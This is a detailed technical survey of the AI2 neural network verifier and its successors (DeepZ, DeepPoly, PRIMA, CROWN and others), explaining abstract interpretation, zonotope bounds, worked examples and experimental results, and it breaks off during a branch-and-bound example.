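# The influence of AI2 (Gehr et al., 2018) on neural network verification

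## How AI2 proves that a network is robust

AI2 (Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence) is a program that tries to prove how a neural network will behave on every input in a region, most often that the network will give them all the same label. Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman, Dana Drachsler-Cohen, Petar Tsankov, Swarat Chaudhuri and Martin Vechev built it at ETH Zurich and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2018.

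*AI2* (Gehr et al., 2018) addresses adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies although it classified the originals correctly. It gives the example of a handwritten 0 that an ordinary network classifies as a 9 after an attacker adds a computed pattern of noise. A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input in a specified region around it. The region depends on the application. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) uses a common one, the set of all inputs in which no coordinate differs from the original by more than δ.

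Testing cannot establish local robustness. If each of the 84 brightest pixels in a picture of a handwritten 8 can be brightened independently, there are more than 10^1154 possible images, by Gehr and colleagues' count. A tester who tries a few million of them and finds no error has learned little about the rest. Aviation engineers had tested a collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of such tests can rule out faulty behaviour in a neural network whose inputs vary continuously.

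A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for the whole region at once. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts, with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. It is harder to also prove something useful about a large network in reasonable time.

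### Verification before AI2

According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021), Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published the first formal verification method for neural networks in 2010. Their networks applied a smooth S-shaped function at each neuron. The method replaced each curve with straight pieces over a number of intervals. This produced an abstract network whose safety implied the safety of the real one, and an automatic solver then checked the abstract network. When the solver found a violation that existed only in the abstract network, the method divided the intervals more finely and tried again.

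This worked on a very small scale. In *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, Lindsey Kuper (2016) describes the case study, a network with three hidden units trained on 141 examples to predict a robot arm's position. Gehr and colleagues put its size at 6 neurons, presumably counting three outputs as well. Urban and Miné report that a tenfold gain in precision made the solver's problem a hundred times larger.

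Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) was the strongest complete verifier when AI2 appeared. It handles networks that use the ReLU function, max(0, x). Each ReLU is in one of two states: it either passes its input through unchanged or outputs 0. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Reluplex therefore delays choosing states. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, by letting a ReLU's recorded input and output disagree temporarily and repairing them later. It splits the problem into two cases only after the same ReLU has needed five repairs.

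Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and just five inputs. They proved, among other things, that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead, and for another property they found a real counterexample. The cost was high even at this size: one local robustness proof took about four hours. (Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, belongs to a later part of the story.)

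Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a general theory of approximating what a computer program can do. An analyser replaces a set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it, then computes with the shape. Urban and Miné describe its use in avionics, where the analyser Astrée rules out run-time errors in C code of up to a few million lines. Gehr and colleagues applied the theory to neural networks and called AI2 "the first sound and scalable analyzer for deep neural networks". They added that no existing sound analyser could handle convolutional networks, the type that dominated image recognition.

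The claim that AI2 was first is wrong as it stands. A year earlier, *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) had presented a specialised solver, Planet, and Urban and Miné list convolutional layers among those it accepts. The AI2 paper does not cite this work. Planet, however, handled much smaller problems. Its test on handwritten digits used a network of a little over a thousand neurons, and the harder questions exceeded a four-hour limit, whereas AI2 handled up to 53,000 neurons. The claim therefore holds if it means that AI2 was the first scalable verifier, but "scalable" has no agreed threshold.

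Urban and Miné's separate claim that AI2 was the first use of abstract interpretation on neural networks also needs qualifying. Pulina and Tacchella cited the Cousots' 1977 paper, Kuper calls their technique "abstract interpretation-inspired", and *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) credits them with the earliest use of abstraction in the field. Planet began by bounding every neuron with interval arithmetic, the simplest analysis that abstract interpretation offers. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) makes the narrower claim that Gehr and colleagues were the first to use zonotopes to verify neural networks, and nothing in the earlier work contradicts it. Over-approximating a network to prove something about it was already eight years old in 2018, but AI2 was new in adopting the whole framework, with a rule for each type of layer and a free choice of shapes.

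### The method, layer by layer

Gehr and colleagues first rewrite the network in a small language of what they call conditional affine transformations. An affine transformation multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A conditional one chooses among several such transformations by simple comparisons, for instance whether a coordinate is negative or which of two coordinates is larger. Chains of these functions cover all the layers that AI2 supports:

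- A fully connected layer is one affine transformation followed by a ReLU on each coordinate, and each ReLU is a choice between two cases.
- A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image. That is also a matrix multiplication, with the filter's weights repeated along the rows and zeros elsewhere. A 2×2 filter on a 4×4 image becomes a matrix of 9 rows and 16 columns.
- A max pooling layer keeps the largest value in each window. For a 2×2 window there are four cases, one for each place where the largest value could be.

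The next choice is the abstract domain, the family of shapes used in the analysis. A box gives each coordinate a lower and an upper bound. It is fast to compute with, but it discards every relation between coordinates. Albarghouthi illustrates the resulting loss of precision with a toy network that adds x to −x. The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1. General polyhedra keep such relations but require far more computation. When Gehr and colleagues tried them, analyzing even their smallest networks took several days.

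Zonotopes lie between the two. A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging over an interval. Two coordinates that share an error term vary together, so in Albarghouthi's example x and −x cancel exactly. Affine transformations are also easy to compute, by applying the matrix to the centre and the weights, and they lose no precision.

AI2 encloses the region of inputs in a shape and transforms that shape at each affine step. At each ReLU, it splits the shape into a part where the coordinate is non-negative, which it leaves unchanged, and a part where the coordinate is negative, in which it sets the coordinate to 0. It then joins the two results into one shape that contains both. Max pooling works the same way with more cases. For zonotopes, the split and the join are both inexact, because part of a zonotope, or the union of two, may not be a zonotope. AI2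 therefore uses a larger zonotope that contains the exact result each time, so the final shape may include outputs that the network never produces. AI2 then intersects the final shape with the region where the network would assign another label. If the intersection is empty, the property holds.

The soundness theorem justifies that last step. For any function in the language and any starting shape, the shape that AI2 computes contains every output the function can produce from a point in the starting shape. Because the theorem carries over from single steps to chains of steps, the proof only needs to show that the basic operations (the affine step, the cut and the join) never lose a point. The theorem applies to real numbers, however, whereas computers round. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) still describes a significant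 gap between soundness in theory and in implementation across the field.

The converse of the theorem fails. If the final shape overlaps the wrong region, AI2's result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of points that the rounding added. Gehr and colleagues call the approach "sound, but incomplete" in a two-page summary of their work.

Much of the lost precision comes from the joins, which AI2 can postpone by carrying a set of up to N zonotopes instead of one, so that the two halves of a cut remain separate. Without a limit, the number of pieces could double at every ReLU, which is the explosion that Reluplex is designed to avoid. When the set grows beyond N, AI2 merges the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, and repeats this until at most N remain. The running time grows polynomially with N.

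### A worked example

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs and a single layer. The layer multiplies the input by the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 1) and applies ReLU to both coordinates. There are four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the aim is to prove that the second output y₂ is always at least as large as the first output y₁. This zonotope contains all four points, with each error term between −1 and 1:

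(1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃)

The matrix turns the first coordinate into twice the first minus the second, and leaves the second as it was:

(0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃)

The first coordinate now ranges from −2 to 2, so AI2 must split the region into a non-negative part and a negative part to apply the ReLU. It does this by restricting the error term ε₂ to the interval from 0 to 1 for the non-negative part and from −1 to 0 for the negative part. Each part still includes some points on the wrong side of zero. The ReLU leaves the non-negative part unchanged and sets the first coordinate to 0 throughout the negative part. The flattened negative part happens to lie inside the non-negative part, so joining the two adds no points. The ReLU on the second coordinate has no effect because its values range from 1 to 3.

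What remains is to compare the outputs. Subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives

y₂ − y₁ = 2 + ε₃ − ε₂,

with ε₂ between 0 and 1 and ε₃ between −1 and 1. The minimum is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which proves that y₂ ≥ y₁. The shared term ε₁ has cancelled. No method could prove a larger margin here, because the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) really do produce two equal outputs.

Boxes fail on the same problem because they cannot represent the fact that a larger second input makes the first output smaller. In the tightest box around the four points, the first input ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 1 to 3. After the matrix, the first coordinate lies between −3 and 3 and the second between 1 and 3. The ReLU narrows the first to between 0 and 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Within this box, the second coordinate minus the first can be as low as 1 − 3 = −2.

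The zonotope also fails to prove some true properties, such as y₁ ≥ 0. A ReLU never returns a negative number, but the inexact cut leaves points in the zonotope with y₁ as low as −1.

### The experiments

Gehr and colleagues report evaluating 20 networks. The text lists 14 fully connected networks, two convolutional ones, and three copies of a convolutional network retrained with defences against attack. They picked 10 images each from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

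The perturbation brightened pixels. For a bound δ, each pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ (where 1 is the brightest) could take any value from its original one up to 1, while all other pixels stayed fixed. Six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties for each dataset.

AI2 finished each analysis within a minute and a half on the MNIST convolutional network and within an hour on the CIFAR-10 one. It proved every property at the smallest bound and at least one at the largest. The choice of shape mattered a great deal on MNIST, where zonotopes proved the property for 8 of 10 images at both δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045, while boxes proved it for none. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, and boxes did as well as zonotopes at the two largest bounds.

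The comparison with Reluplex used the fully connected MNIST networks and a limit of one hour per property. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two programs proved roughly the same properties, apart from some on which Reluplex crashed. On a larger network, with six layers of 200 neurons each, AI2 with sets of 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On nine layers of 200, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for a property that AI2 had proved in minutes.

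AI2 scaled better by these numbers, but it does not replace Reluplex. Reluplex disproved some properties of the largest network and returned counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do. Reluplex was also developed on networks with five inputs, whereas an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

The gain from using many zonotopes is harder to determine. On the nine-layer network, a single zonotope proved 43 properties, and Gehr and colleagues report 45 for sets of 64 zonotopes. But they also write that the sets proved more properties at each of the four largest bounds, which would require a total of at least 47, so one of the figures must be wrong.

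The 60 results are also narrower evidence than 60 independent tests would be, because they cover only ten images at six bounds each, and for each image the region with a smaller bound lies inside the region with a larger one. Brightening is also a mild change. In the picture of the 8, the largest bound lets 84 of the 784 pixels change, each by at most 0.085. Gehr and colleagues observe that a single zonotope exactly captures the more usual threat, in which every pixel may move up or down by up to a fixed amount, but they report no experiments on it. The team tested it in its next system, DeepZ.

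The last experiment used AI2 to evaluate defences. Gehr and colleagues retrained the MNIST convolutional network in three ways. GSS adds a penalty based on the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves an image one step in a direction computed to mislead the network. Ensemble training adds attacks computed on other networks. MMSTV trains on images already altered by a multi-step version of the attack. For each of 20 random images, they then searched for the greatest distance along the attack direction over which AI2 could prove that the label stays the same.

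| Network | Average verified bound |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.026 |
| GSS | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 |
| MMSTV | 0.209 |

MMSTV had the largest proven bound on all 20 images, on average five times that of the next best defence. This ranking agrees with other evidence from the time that the two weaker defences were insufficient. But each test covers only a line segment, which is one direction in a 784-dimensional space, and an attacker can choose another. The bound also depends on the verifier. When AI2 can't prove robustness for a larger region, either the network misclassifies some input in it or the zonotopes are too loose to show that it doesn't.

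## From AI2 to DeepZ, DeepPoly and PRIMA

AI2's shapes came from the analysis of ordinary programs, and they were either too imprecise or, like general polyhedra, too slow for many networks. Over the next four years, researchers at ETH Zurich kept the layer-by-layer method and designed new shapes and rules for neural networks. Gehr is the second author of DeepZ, DeepPoly, RefineZono and the training method DiffAI, but he is not an author of GPUPoly, kPoly or PRIMA. Martin Vechev co-wrote all seven, and Gagandeep Singh is the first author of four. ETH SRI's *Safe Artificial Intelligence*, the group's list of papers, also lists Gehr as a co-author of work on geometric changes to images and on generative models.

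### Why polyhedra were too slow

A program can store a polyhedron as a list of linear constraints or as a list of corners. Constraints make it easy to cut a polyhedron in two, because each half needs only one more constraint, while corners make it easy to join two polyhedra, because the corners of both together describe the result. AI2 cuts and then joins at a ReLU, so an analyser has to keep converting between the two lists. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2022) notes that this conversion is NP-hard in both directions. One list can also be much longer than the other. If every pixel of an MNIST image can vary within an interval, the region has 1,568 constraints and 2^784 corners.

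Networks also differ from the programs that computer scientists designed these shapes for. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel et al., 2025) states that a network has many nonlinear steps but typically no loops. A shape for networks therefore needs a fast and fairly tight rule for functions like ReLU, and it can do without most of the methods for handling loops.

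### DeepZ and DeepPoly

DeepZ, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, kept AI2's zonotopes and dropped the split and the join. Suppose that the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output equals the input, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Both cases are exact. In the remaining case, DeepZ returns

λx + μ + με, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

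where ε is a new error term between −1 and 1. The result is already a zonotope, so there is nothing to cut or merge. It also keeps the error terms of x, scaled by λ, and with them the relations between this neuron and others.

The new rule made the analysis much faster. Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ verified 97% of cases on a network with 88,500 hidden units, in 133 seconds on average, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. AI2's experiments had used smaller networks and milder input changes. DeepZ also handles the smooth functions tanh and sigmoid, and its proofs allow for floating-point rounding, which AI2's soundness theorem does not cover.

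*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, which goes back to polyhedra but strictly limits them. Each neuron gets one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, plus a numerical minimum and maximum. A network with n neurons therefore has 2n linear constraints, whereas general polyhedra can need exponentially many.

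The precision comes from substituting these bounds back towards the input. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues give a small example in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1. The first layer computes x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, and ReLUs turn these into x₅ and x₆. The next neuron is x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆, and the aim is to prove that it never exceeds 4.

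Both x₃ and x₄ range from −2 to 2, and DeepPoly's upper bounds after the ReLUs are x₅ ≤ 1 + x₃/2 and x₆ ≤ 1 + x₄/2. The numerical maximum of each is 2, so plain interval arithmetic gives x₇ ≤ 6. Substitution gives

x₇ ≤ 3 + x₃/2 + x₄ = 3 + 3x₁/2 − x₂/2 ≤ 5.

The two occurrences of x₂ have opposite signs and partly cancel, but interval arithmetic cannot account for this. The bound is still too weak for the proof.

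Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to verify a network against image rotations in which each new pixel is a blend of several old ones. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before. A single shape enclosing the images for the whole range of angles is too loose, so they divided the range into many small ones, enclosed the images for each in its own shape and proved the property for each.

### Four regions for one neuron

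The differences between these methods are easiest to see on a single ReLU, y = max(0, x), with x between −1 and 2. Each method encloses the function's bent graph in a region of the plane, and a smaller region contains fewer points that the function cannot produce.

- **Box.** The output ranges from 0 to 2, whatever the input. The region is 3 wide and 2 high, so its area is 6.
- **DeepZ.** Here λ = 2/3 and μ = 1/3, so y lies between 2x/3 and 2x/3 + 2/3. This is a parallelogram with a vertical gap of 2/3 and a width of 3, and its area is 2.
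- **DeepPoly.** The upper bound is the line through the graph's two ends, 2(x + 1)/3. The lower bound can be either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x. The first gives a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2), of area 3. The second gives one with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 0) and (2, 2). Its vertical side is 1 long and its width is 3, so its area is 1.5. DeepPoly takes the smaller.
- **Tightest convex region.** With both lower bounds at once, the corners are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The base is 1 and the height is 2, so the area is 1.

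DeepPoly discards one of the lower bounds because keeping both could multiply the number of constraints as the analysis moves through the layers.

For other intervals around zero, DeepZ's area is −ul, exactly twice that of the tightest triangle. DeepPoly's area is half the width of the interval times the smaller of u and −l. This equals DeepZ's area when the interval is symmetric around zero and is smaller otherwise, so DeepPoly gains most on lopsided intervals. But a smaller area does not guarantee a better bound. At x = −1, DeepPoly's region reaches down to y = −1 and DeepZ's only to −2/3, so neither region contains the other. The evidence that DeepPoly is more precise than DeepZ comes from Singh and colleagues' experiments with whole networks.

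### Solvers and graphics processors

All of these regions shrink when l and u move closer together. RefineZono, introduced by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, therefore uses an optimisation solver to tighten l and u before it applies DeepZ's rule. For early layers it uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which a variable restricted to 0 or 1 records the state of each ReLU. This encoding is exact but becomes slow to solve as the analysis goes deeper, so for later layers RefineZono switches to ordinary linear programming with the tightest triangle in place of each ReLU. It gives priority to neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights. It can also stop the solver early, because the bounds found so far are still valid.

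In a toy network from the same paper, the goal is to prove that one output always exceeds another. DeepZ alone gives a lower bound of 1.65 for the first output and an upper bound of 3.6 for the second, which is not enough to prove this. Refinement tightens the bounds to 3.25 and 3, which completes the proof. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, RefineZono needed 14 minutes for images on which a purely mixed-integer verifier did not finish in several days. The refinement step also works with other abstract domains, and Singh and colleagues credit the AI2 paper with first showing that any such domain yields a way to certify ReLU networks.

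To speed up DeepPoly, Serre, Müller and colleagues introduced GPUPoly, which runs on graphics processors, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. For a network with L layers of N neurons, the work grows in proportion to LN² for interval arithmetic and to L²N³ for DeepPoly, mainly because of back-substitution. GPUPoly therefore runs interval arithmetic first. If the intervals show that a ReLU's input never changes sign, the exact rule applies and the program can skip back-substitution for that neuron. GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks, but the shortcut saves no time on networks trained on adversarial examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack.

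The group released RefineZono, kPoly and PRIMA as parts of ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks. This open-source toolkit let other researchers run the verifiers and reuse the group's test networks.

### The limit on treating neurons separately

The triangle of area 1 is the best possible result for any method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much a verifier would gain by using that triangle for every ReLU and solving the resulting problem exactly. Their framework covers AI2, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, a separately developed verifier whose bounds are equivalent to DeepPoly's. It also covers methods that solve the dual of the optimisation problem, and Salman and colleagues proved that these face the same limit.

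The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. One compared the largest radius that a verifier could prove safe with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. The exact solution improved only slightly on an older, faster method, and PGD's radius was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proven one.

A stronger attack might have succeeded at a smaller radius, so that gap alone does not prove that the verifiers were imprecise. But Salman and colleagues also compared the share of images that each method left unproved with exact results from a mixed-integer solver, where these were available, and the best triangle-based verifier narrowed this second gap only slightly too. Better algorithms for the same relaxation were therefore unlikely to help much. The result does not apply to verifiers that split the problem into cases, or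 to those that relate several neurons to one another.

### Bounding neurons in groups

In the earlier example, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first ReLU's input x₃ is 0, so its output x₅ must also be 0. But the triangle allows x₅ to be as large as 1, so even the tightest relaxation of each ReLU separately gives x₇ ≤ 5.

kPoly, by Singh and colleagues, looks at both ReLUs together. Twice a ReLU's output minus its input is the absolute value of the input. On their own, |x₃| and |x₄| can each reach 2, but their sum cannot exceed 2 either, because it equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. In terms of the outputs, this means that x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1 + (x₃ + x₄)/2 = 1 + x₁. Together with the old bound on x₆, it gives

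x₇ = (x₅ + x₆) + x₆ ≤ (1 + x₁) + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ 4,

which is the property to be proved. The inputs 1 and −1 attain the bound, so no method could improve it.

On an MNIST network with layers of 200 neurons, joint bounds for groups of three neurons reduced the volume of the final box by a factor of 1.5 billion compared with separate triangles. Because the box has ten dimensions, one per digit, its sides became only about eight times shorter on average. In a more informative test on 100 images with a convolutional network, kPoly proved 20 images robust with separate triangles and 35 with groups.

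*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit without grouping neurons. It adds tighter constraints for each individual neuron by treating the ReLU together with the affine step before it. Its slower and more precise algorithm, OptC2V, became one of PRIMA's main competitors.

kPoly computes the exact convex hull for each group, which can take minutes for a group of four, so it can only afford a few groups with little overlap. PRIMA instead uses many small overlapping groups, usually of three neurons. It first encloses the inputs of a group in a simple polyhedron with at most 26 constraints and splits that into pieces on which every ReLU is linear. Then it adds the outputs one at a time and merges the pieces after each addition. The merging uses a new approximate method that is always sound, runs in polynomial time and is exact in up to three dimensions. This cut the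 time for a group of four to less than 50 milliseconds. A linear-programming solver finally combines the constraints from all groups.

The table combines results from the kPoly and PRIMA papers. It shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each verifier proved robust. The last column counts the images for which no attack succeeded, which is the most any verifier could prove robust.

| Network, training and radius | Correctly classified | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit |
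|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100, ordinary, 0.026 | 960 | 160 | 312 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
| MNIST 8×200, ordinary, 0.015 | 950 | 259 | 316 | 506 | 612 | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, ordinary, 0.12 | 980 | 158 | 179 | 347 | 640 | 733 |
| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI, 0.3 | 929 | 711 | 648 | 736 | 775 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, PGD, 2/255 | 630 | 359 | 347 | 399 | 458 | 481 |

PRIMA has the best result in every row, with the widest margins on the networks with ordinary training. On ConvSmall for MNIST, it proved 640 images robust, compared with 436 for OptC2V. Many cases still remained unresolved. On the 5×100 network, the attacks failed on 332 images that PRIMA also could not prove robust.

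PRIMA is much slower than DeepPoly. On the 5×100 network, DeepPoly took 0.3 seconds per image and PRIMA took 159. PRIMA needed 395 seconds on the 8×200 network, although it averaged only 5.5 on the DiffAI-trained network. In the PRIMA preprint, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) identify the linear-programming solver, which ran on ordinary processors, as the main bottleneck. Results were mixed against β-CROWN, a rival that runs on graphics processors and splits problems into cases. Out of 100 CIFAR-10 images, PRIMA verified 57 and β-CROWN 43 on one network, while PRIMA verified 43 and β-CROWN 46 on another.

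PRIMA also extended joint bounds to tanh and sigmoid. On one tanh network, the preprint reports proofs for 52 of 100 images, compared with 18 for DeepPoly. The experiments also include a network with 107,032 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255, GPUPoly guaranteed a range of angles 19.63° wide on average, and PRIMA narrowed it to 16.54°. A range that wide would be of little use to a driver, but the network's predictions were already off by 7.37° on average without any attack.

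### Training on the bounds

A network is much easier to verify if it has been trained for verification. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced DiffAI to do this in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is on each example. DiffAI encloses a region around the example in a shape, passes the shape through the network and computes the loss from the resulting bounds. With boxes, the loss uses the lower bound on the correct label's score and the upper bounds on the other labels' scores. The bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, so the usual gradient methods can adjust the weights to improve them.

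The table above gives an idea of the effect. DeepPoly proved robustness for 711 images on the DiffAI-trained network at a radius of 0.3, but for only 158 on the normally trained convolutional network at 0.12. The two networks differ in size, so this is not a controlled comparison. The DiffAI network also classified fewer images correctly than any other MNIST network in the table.

In 2019, Singh and colleagues expected DeepPoly's more precise rules to improve DiffAI-style training. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues are more cautious. Loose bounds can over-constrain a network and reduce its accuracy, but precise verifiers can complicate the optimisation so much that training ends in a worse solution. Precise verifiers also need more computation, and training has to run the verifier at every step.

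DeepPoly's lower bound can cause this difficulty because it switches from y ≥ 0 to y ≥ x when u exceeds −l. The two regions have equal areas at the switch, but they lead to different bounds in later layers, so a tiny change in the weights can make the loss jump. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights. Their looseness also matters less during training than when verifying a finished network, because training can move the weights to values for which intervals are fairly accurate. A developer can also train a network with intervals and use a much tighter verifier for the final proof.

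Certified training still worked this way in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of networks trained with MTL-IBP, which adds a loss from interval bounds to a loss from adversarial examples. The verifier α,β-CROWN, the successor to β-CROWN, then had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

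| Radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The best certified accuracies in this benchmark are therefore 66.04% at the smaller radius and 35.49% at the larger one. Other published networks may do better.

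Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, argues that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for the field. The results at 2/255 support this. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all the timeouts were robust images, it would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though no one can prove it. At 8/255, verification is much less of a limit, because even a perfect verifier could raise the best certified accuracy by at most 1.34 percentage points. The remaining gap of about 20 points to standard accuracy consists of images that the network classifies correctly until an attacker perturbs them, and only better training can close it.

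## CROWN, Marabou and the verification competitions

α,β-CROWN, the verifier in that benchmark, did not grow out of AI2. Its ideas come from papers that researchers at other universities published from late 2017 onwards, the earliest of them several months before Gehr and colleagues presented AI2. The two lines of work arrived at nearly the same way of bounding a ReLU, so it is easy to credit one with the achievements of the other.

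### Linear bounds outside ETH Zurich

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) wanted to train provably robust networks. They asked how small the correct label's lead over another label can become within the region of allowed inputs. To make this a linear program, they replaced each ReLU with the tightest triangle, which Ehlers had already used in Planet. Solving the program for every image and every wrong label would have been too slow, so they used its dual, a second optimisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid bound on the first. They found such a solution with one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network.

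Their formula contains a free number α between 0 and 1 for each ReLU whose input can have either sign. They set α to u/(u − l), where l and u are again the bounds on the ReLU's input. For an MNIST network trained on these bounds, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 5.82%. The PGD attack raised the error to 4.11%.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which needs no linear program. Fast-Lin encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and substitutes these bounds back to the input. The region between the lines is the same parallelogram that DeepZ uses. On toy MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, but its guarantees were weaker. For one of these networks, the smallest per-pixel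 change that could change its classification averaged 0.078, while Fast-Lin could guarantee robustness only up to 0.031. Neither of these two papers cites AI2, but Weng and colleagues cite Wong and Kolter.

CROWN followed in November 2018. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, kept Fast-Lin's upper line and gave the lower line a slope of its own. Any line y = ax with a between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. The area between the two is

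(al² + (1 − a)u²)/2,

which is smallest at a = 1 if u is larger than −l, and at a = 0 if it is smaller. CROWN chooses a accordingly. This is also DeepPoly's rule of taking the smaller triangle. The two methods also share the upper line, the back-substitution and the growth of the running time with L²N³. They can differ only in a tie, when u = −l.

CROWN's guaranteed radii were about 20% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but took roughly twice as long to compute. CROWN also handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan activations, and Zhang and colleagues presented this generality as its main advantage.

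The CROWN paper mentions AI2 in one sentence on related work, as a recent method that uses zonotopes to prove robustness for ReLU networks, but does not include it in its table of earlier methods or its experiments. It presents CROWN as a generalisation of Fast-Lin, and CROWN does reduce to Fast-Lin when the slope a of the lower bound on each unstable ReLU is set to u/(u − l), where l and u are the bounds on the neuron's input. Nothing in the method depends on AI2. DeepPoly, published a few months later, uses the same ReLU bounds but was developed from AI2 and DeepZ.

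### Alpha, beta and branch and bound

All these methods are incomplete on their own. α,β-CROWN makes them complete by combining them with branch and bound, which can be illustrated with a very small network. The network has one input x between −2 and 2, and its output is ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x). The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 0. This is true because ReLU never decreases, but a verifier has to derive it from bounds.

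The upper line for the first ReLU is (x + 2)/4. With the lower line αx for the second, the output is at most

1/2 + (1/4 − α)x ≤ 1/2 + 2|1/4 − α|.

CROWN's rule sets α = 1 here, which gives a bound of 2. Setting α = 0 gives 1, and α = 1/4 gives 1/2. Because every α between 0 and 1 yields a valid bound, a program can search for the best value without losing soundness. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fast and Complete* by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. They tuned the variable that Wong and Kolter had fixed.

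Tuning the slopes in early layers also narrows l and u in later ones. The result can therefore be tighter than that of a linear-programming solver that has to work with fixed l and u. It still cannot pass the limit that Salman and colleagues measured for separate triangles, which in this example is 1/2. To prove the property, the verifier has to split the problem. Two ReLUs with two states each give four cases, and within each case the output is a linear function of x:

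| Sign of x − 1 | Sign of x | Output | Upper bound, ignoring the signs | Upper bound with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | −x | 2 | 0 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x − 1 | 1 | −1 |

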